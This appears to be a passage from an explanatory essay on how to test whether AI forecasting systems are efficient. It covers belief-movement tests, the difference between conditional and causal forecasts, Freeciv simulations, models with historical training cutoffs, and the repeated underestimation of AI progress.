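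Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, proved that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals its expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and the uncertainty of a forecast $p$ is $p(1-p)$. Between dates 0 and $T$,

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)\right].$$

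Their example is the chance that two fair coins both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the starting uncertainty.

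A forecast that keeps changing without becoming more certain can fail this test on a single question. If it starts at 50%, its total movement until the question settles should average 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69. A forecast that swung between 40% and 60% every day would exceed that limit in about ten weeks. However, a single series can't prove that a forecast moves too little.

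The researchers also examined more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, these forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Nordhaus's forecasters moved their forecasts too little, perhaps because people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as described in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021).

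Random variation between an AI's runs can look like overreaction. If a forecast varies from run to run with a standard deviation of five percentage points, this noise adds an average of 0.005 to movement with each revision. Over 100 daily revisions it adds 0.5, which is twice the total movement expected from an efficient forecast that starts at 50%. This noise doesn't mean that the AI misreads news, and averaging several runs would reduce it.

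Research on language models has found errors in both directions. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's belief at one step of its reasoning predicted how that belief changed at the next. In 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning, higher initial beliefs were followed by larger increases or smaller decreases, which the researchers interpret as entrenchment. The effect was small on forecasting questions, averaging 0.37 points per step for every ten points of initial belief. Larger predictable changes were associated with worse Brier scores.

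That study tested how models reason without giving them new evidence between steps. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how five leading models responded to new laboratory data, and found that all five overreacted, even after correcting for noise. Both studies used another language model to infer the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, but Akke and colleagues also got similar results from the experiments the models chose.

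Neither study tested how a leading forecasting system revises its probabilities of world events as news arrives. *FutureSim*, the news replay described earlier, could provide the series of forecasts needed for such a test. In its replay of January to March 2026, many agents were worse calibrated than a forecaster that always gave the same probability.

Forecasts can improve with each revision and still be inefficient. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that its agents' Brier scores generally improved between their first and last updates. For an efficient forecaster, the expected improvement in Brier score equals the expected movement in its forecasts, so an improvement smaller than the movement would suggest that some of the movement was unnecessary.

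An AI that never changes its forecast passes Nordhaus's test, however bad the forecast is. If an AI starts with wrong probabilities but learns from events, its forecasts will tend to drift in one direction, though on a question about 2040 this may take years to appear.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Many decisions depend on what would happen if somebody acted. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, while a causal forecast predicts what would change if somebody made the other event happen. The two can differ even when both are correct.

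Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition has a 70% chance of winning if it is weak and 30% if it is strong. The chance of a recession the following year is 60% after a weak economy and 20% after a strong one, whoever wins. Then

$$P(\text{recession} \mid \text{opposition wins}) = 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48.$$

If the opposition loses, the chance is 0.32. The correct conditional forecasts differ by 16 percentage points, although the opposition's victory has no effect on the economy. A voter who treated them as causal forecasts would make a serious mistake.

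Testers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If the conditions have a 10% chance on average, a test that needs 440 scored forecasts has to start with about 4,400. Testers can't score a causal forecast this way because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise.

Astral Codex Ten describes one proposed solution, which is to ask the AI many conditional questions that differ only in the decision and hold fixed everything else that might matter. Ten yes-or-no background variables produce more than 1,000 combinations, too many for a human panel to forecast but feasible for an AI. The method works only if the variables include every important common cause of the decision and the outcome, and nobody has published a study of how well it works.

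FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* instead restricts the problem to a decision that one person will make soon and can't easily reverse, and gives the AI that person's full context. If the AI already knows everything that influences the decision, it learns nothing more about the state of the world from what the person decides. The conditional forecast is then much closer to a causal one, but the tester can rarely check that the context is complete.

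### Simulated worlds

A computer game can supply the missing outcomes because researchers can replay it from the same point. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete over many centuries. Forecasters receive a report on the game at turn 60 and predict events between turns 90 and 270. The researchers can also change one thing in a saved game, such as a civilisation's form of government, and continue the game to see what happens.

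Without any such changes, nine leading models had an average Brier score of 0.205 on forecasts 30 turns ahead. The average was 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The models could read the reports accurately, so misunderstanding the current position doesn't explain these errors. But the 4,655 yes-or-no questions came from only 11 games, so the results at each horizon could depend heavily on a few events.

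The models also underestimated the risk of disaster. They forecast a level that a civilisation's treasury should have had only a 10% chance of falling below, but at the longest horizons it fell below that level about half the time. Anyone who had noticed this pattern in earlier games could have corrected the forecasts.

In the causal tests, the researchers changed a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. For both changes, every model forecast the altered game better when told about the change. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score barely changed when researchers added a meaningless condition, but worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 with the real change of government. The model was therefore responding to the content of the condition, but this doesn't show that it estimated the effect well. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations.

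They also propose replaying each game many times with different random events. After 400 replays, the tester could estimate an event's true chance with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. That would remove most of the luck, so the tester could see whether a forecast was too high or too low. People could then try to predict the direction of the AI's errors. So far, only ten people have taken part in a pilot with 24 questions, and their combined forecast was no better than giving every possible answer the same probability.

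Using the results for real decisions requires assuming that skill at forecasting the game Freeciv carries over to real events. The rankings of 30 models on Freeciv had a correlation of 0.43 with their rankings on ForecastBench's database questions. The correlation was 0.63 at the shortest horizon but only 0.17 at 150 turns. Freeciv also has fixed rules and opponents that follow simple programs, whereas people change the rules and react to one another.

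Astral Codex Ten suggests a weaker assumption, that the difference between an AI's ordinary and causal forecasts is similar in Freeciv and the real world, even if one is harder to forecast than the other. Testing this would require known real-world causal effects, such as the results of randomised trials that the AI hasn't seen.

### Models that know only the past

An ordinary backtest can't test long-range forecasts. To score a ten-year forecast today, the tester would have to pose the question as if it were ten years ago, but FutureSearch points out that current models learned about those ten years in training. Astral Codex Ten says the ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI before asking it to forecast them.

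A model trained only on text from before 1930, for example, could forecast the following decades. Its training text would have to exclude any introductions, footnotes and corrections added later. The result would apply to a current AI only if the two models made similar kinds of errors, even though the pre-1930 model would have learned from far less text, with almost nothing in it about computers.

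As in shorter backtests, the choice of questions could reveal the future, because someone who knows that antibiotics and nuclear weapons mattered is likely to ask about them. So the tester should use questions that people wrote at the time, or generate questions by applying a fixed rule to old statistics.

A thousand forecasts made in 1930 would also all be affected by the Depression and the Second World War. Testing several models with different cutoffs would help, but even a century contains only ten separate decades. Such a test could reveal a large error, such as consistently underestimating technological change, but it could not show that an AI was free of small ones.

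Old human forecasts are an imperfect comparison. Forecasters in past exercises often had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate, according to a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, so an AI that beat them would not necessarily be efficient relative to people trying hard today.

### Underestimating AI progress

AI progress is an unusually good place to look for predictable errors. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. These forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, which may work badly if AI follows steady trends in computing power and performance. If so, people could correct the forecasts by predicting faster progress.

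One of its examples is a forecast from summer 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these mathematical problems. The example presumably refers to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, on which OpenAI claimed a result in September 2026. Whether the 5% forecast was wrong depends on whether its question required a claimed solution, a proof accepted by mathematicians, or a prize from the institute, which waits at least two years after publication before awarding one. Even an undisputed solution would prove little by itself, since 5% events sometimes happen.

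Some experts reply that the underestimates are correlated and should count as one mistake. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so forecasters who misjudged the general pace between 2022 and 2026 would have been wrong about many questions at once. They might do better once they have learned from it.

This reply is convincing for forecasts made at the same time, but less so for forecasts made in successive years. People who forecast progress in 2025 had already seen the results for 2024. Efficient forecasters would have used those results, so nobody could have predicted that they would underestimate again. Repeated underestimates in separate years would therefore be evidence of a persistent error, even if all the questions within each year were correlated. The existing examples are weaker evidence because people may remember the underestimates and forget the forecasts that were correct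 or too high.

A record that could decide between the two explanations would fix the following in advance:

- One index of AI progress, combining measures such as test scores, business adoption and revenue. Its components and weights would stay the same throughout.
- A forecast every quarter from the same panel of people and the same AI system. Each would give a median for the index at the end of the quarter, after seeing the previous result.
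- A simple rival forecast that extends the index's trend over the previous two years.
- A test of 20 quarters that concludes there is a persistent error if a forecaster is too low in at least 15.

An efficient forecaster's median is too low half the time, so it would have a 2% chance of failing this test. Correlation between the components doesn't matter because each quarter provides only one result. If a forecaster's median had an 80% chance of being too low each quarter, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. An efficient forecaster would be about 87 times as likely as one with that bias to be too low in exactly ten quarters.

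The test would take five years, but a betting test could finish sooner. A bettor who staked half their money each quarter on the index exceeding the median would have 1.5 times as much after a win and half as much after a loss. Eight wins in a row would multiply the money by more than 20, which is enough to reject efficiency after two years.

The rival forecast would show whether people already had a useful way to correct the AI's forecasts. If the trend predicted the AI's errors, anyone who could extend a line on a graph could improve them. Changing the AI's instructions is probably not enough. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI asked to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what those views imply.

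### From the short term to the long term

Success on short-term questions is some evidence that an AI can find relevant information and weigh it sensibly, which also matters for long-term questions. But an error that is too small to notice over a year can grow over longer periods. For example, an AI might think an event has a 1% chance of happening each year when the chance is actually 2%.

| Horizon | True chance | AI's forecast | Added to expected Brier score |
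|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 10 years | 18% | 10% | 0.008 |
| 30 years | 45% | 26% | 0.038 |

A tester using one-year questions about events like this would need nearly 1,000 independent events to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. Over 30 years, the same error is larger than the gap ForecastBench first found between superforecasters and the best AI model.

Habits that improve short-term forecasts can also make long-term forecasts less accurate. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of assuming that things will change more slowly than expected. Forecasters rewarded for short-term accuracy may learn this rule and then apply it to periods long enough for major changes. Training AIs on questions that resolve within weeks could teach them the same habit.

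Long-term questions are not always less predictable than short-term ones. Astral Codex Ten suggests that someone who understood AI and economics extremely well might be able to predict whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. A football match next week could depend much more on luck. If so, good reasoning has more room to improve on an AI's forecasts for some long-term questions, and good results on short-term questions would be weak evidence that the AI is efficient on those long-term ones.

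A tester can learn more about long-term forecasts by linking them to earlier events. For example, an AI might give a technology a 40% chance of being in widespread use by 2040. It might also give a one-third chance that a working prototype appears by 2028, and say that the 2040 forecast would be 60% with a prototype and 30% without one. These numbers are consistent because

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.3 = 0.4.$$

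In 2028, the tester can score the prototype forecast and check whether the AI has changed its 2040 forecast as it said it would. Other news will also affect that forecast, so the comparison needs many such questions. If the AI's forecasts usually stay near 40% when prototypes fail to appear, and no other news explains it, then either its earlier conditional forecasts were too low or its new forecasts are too high. The tester would find this inconsistency about 12 years before the outcome, but could not tell from the 2028 results alone which forecast was wrong.
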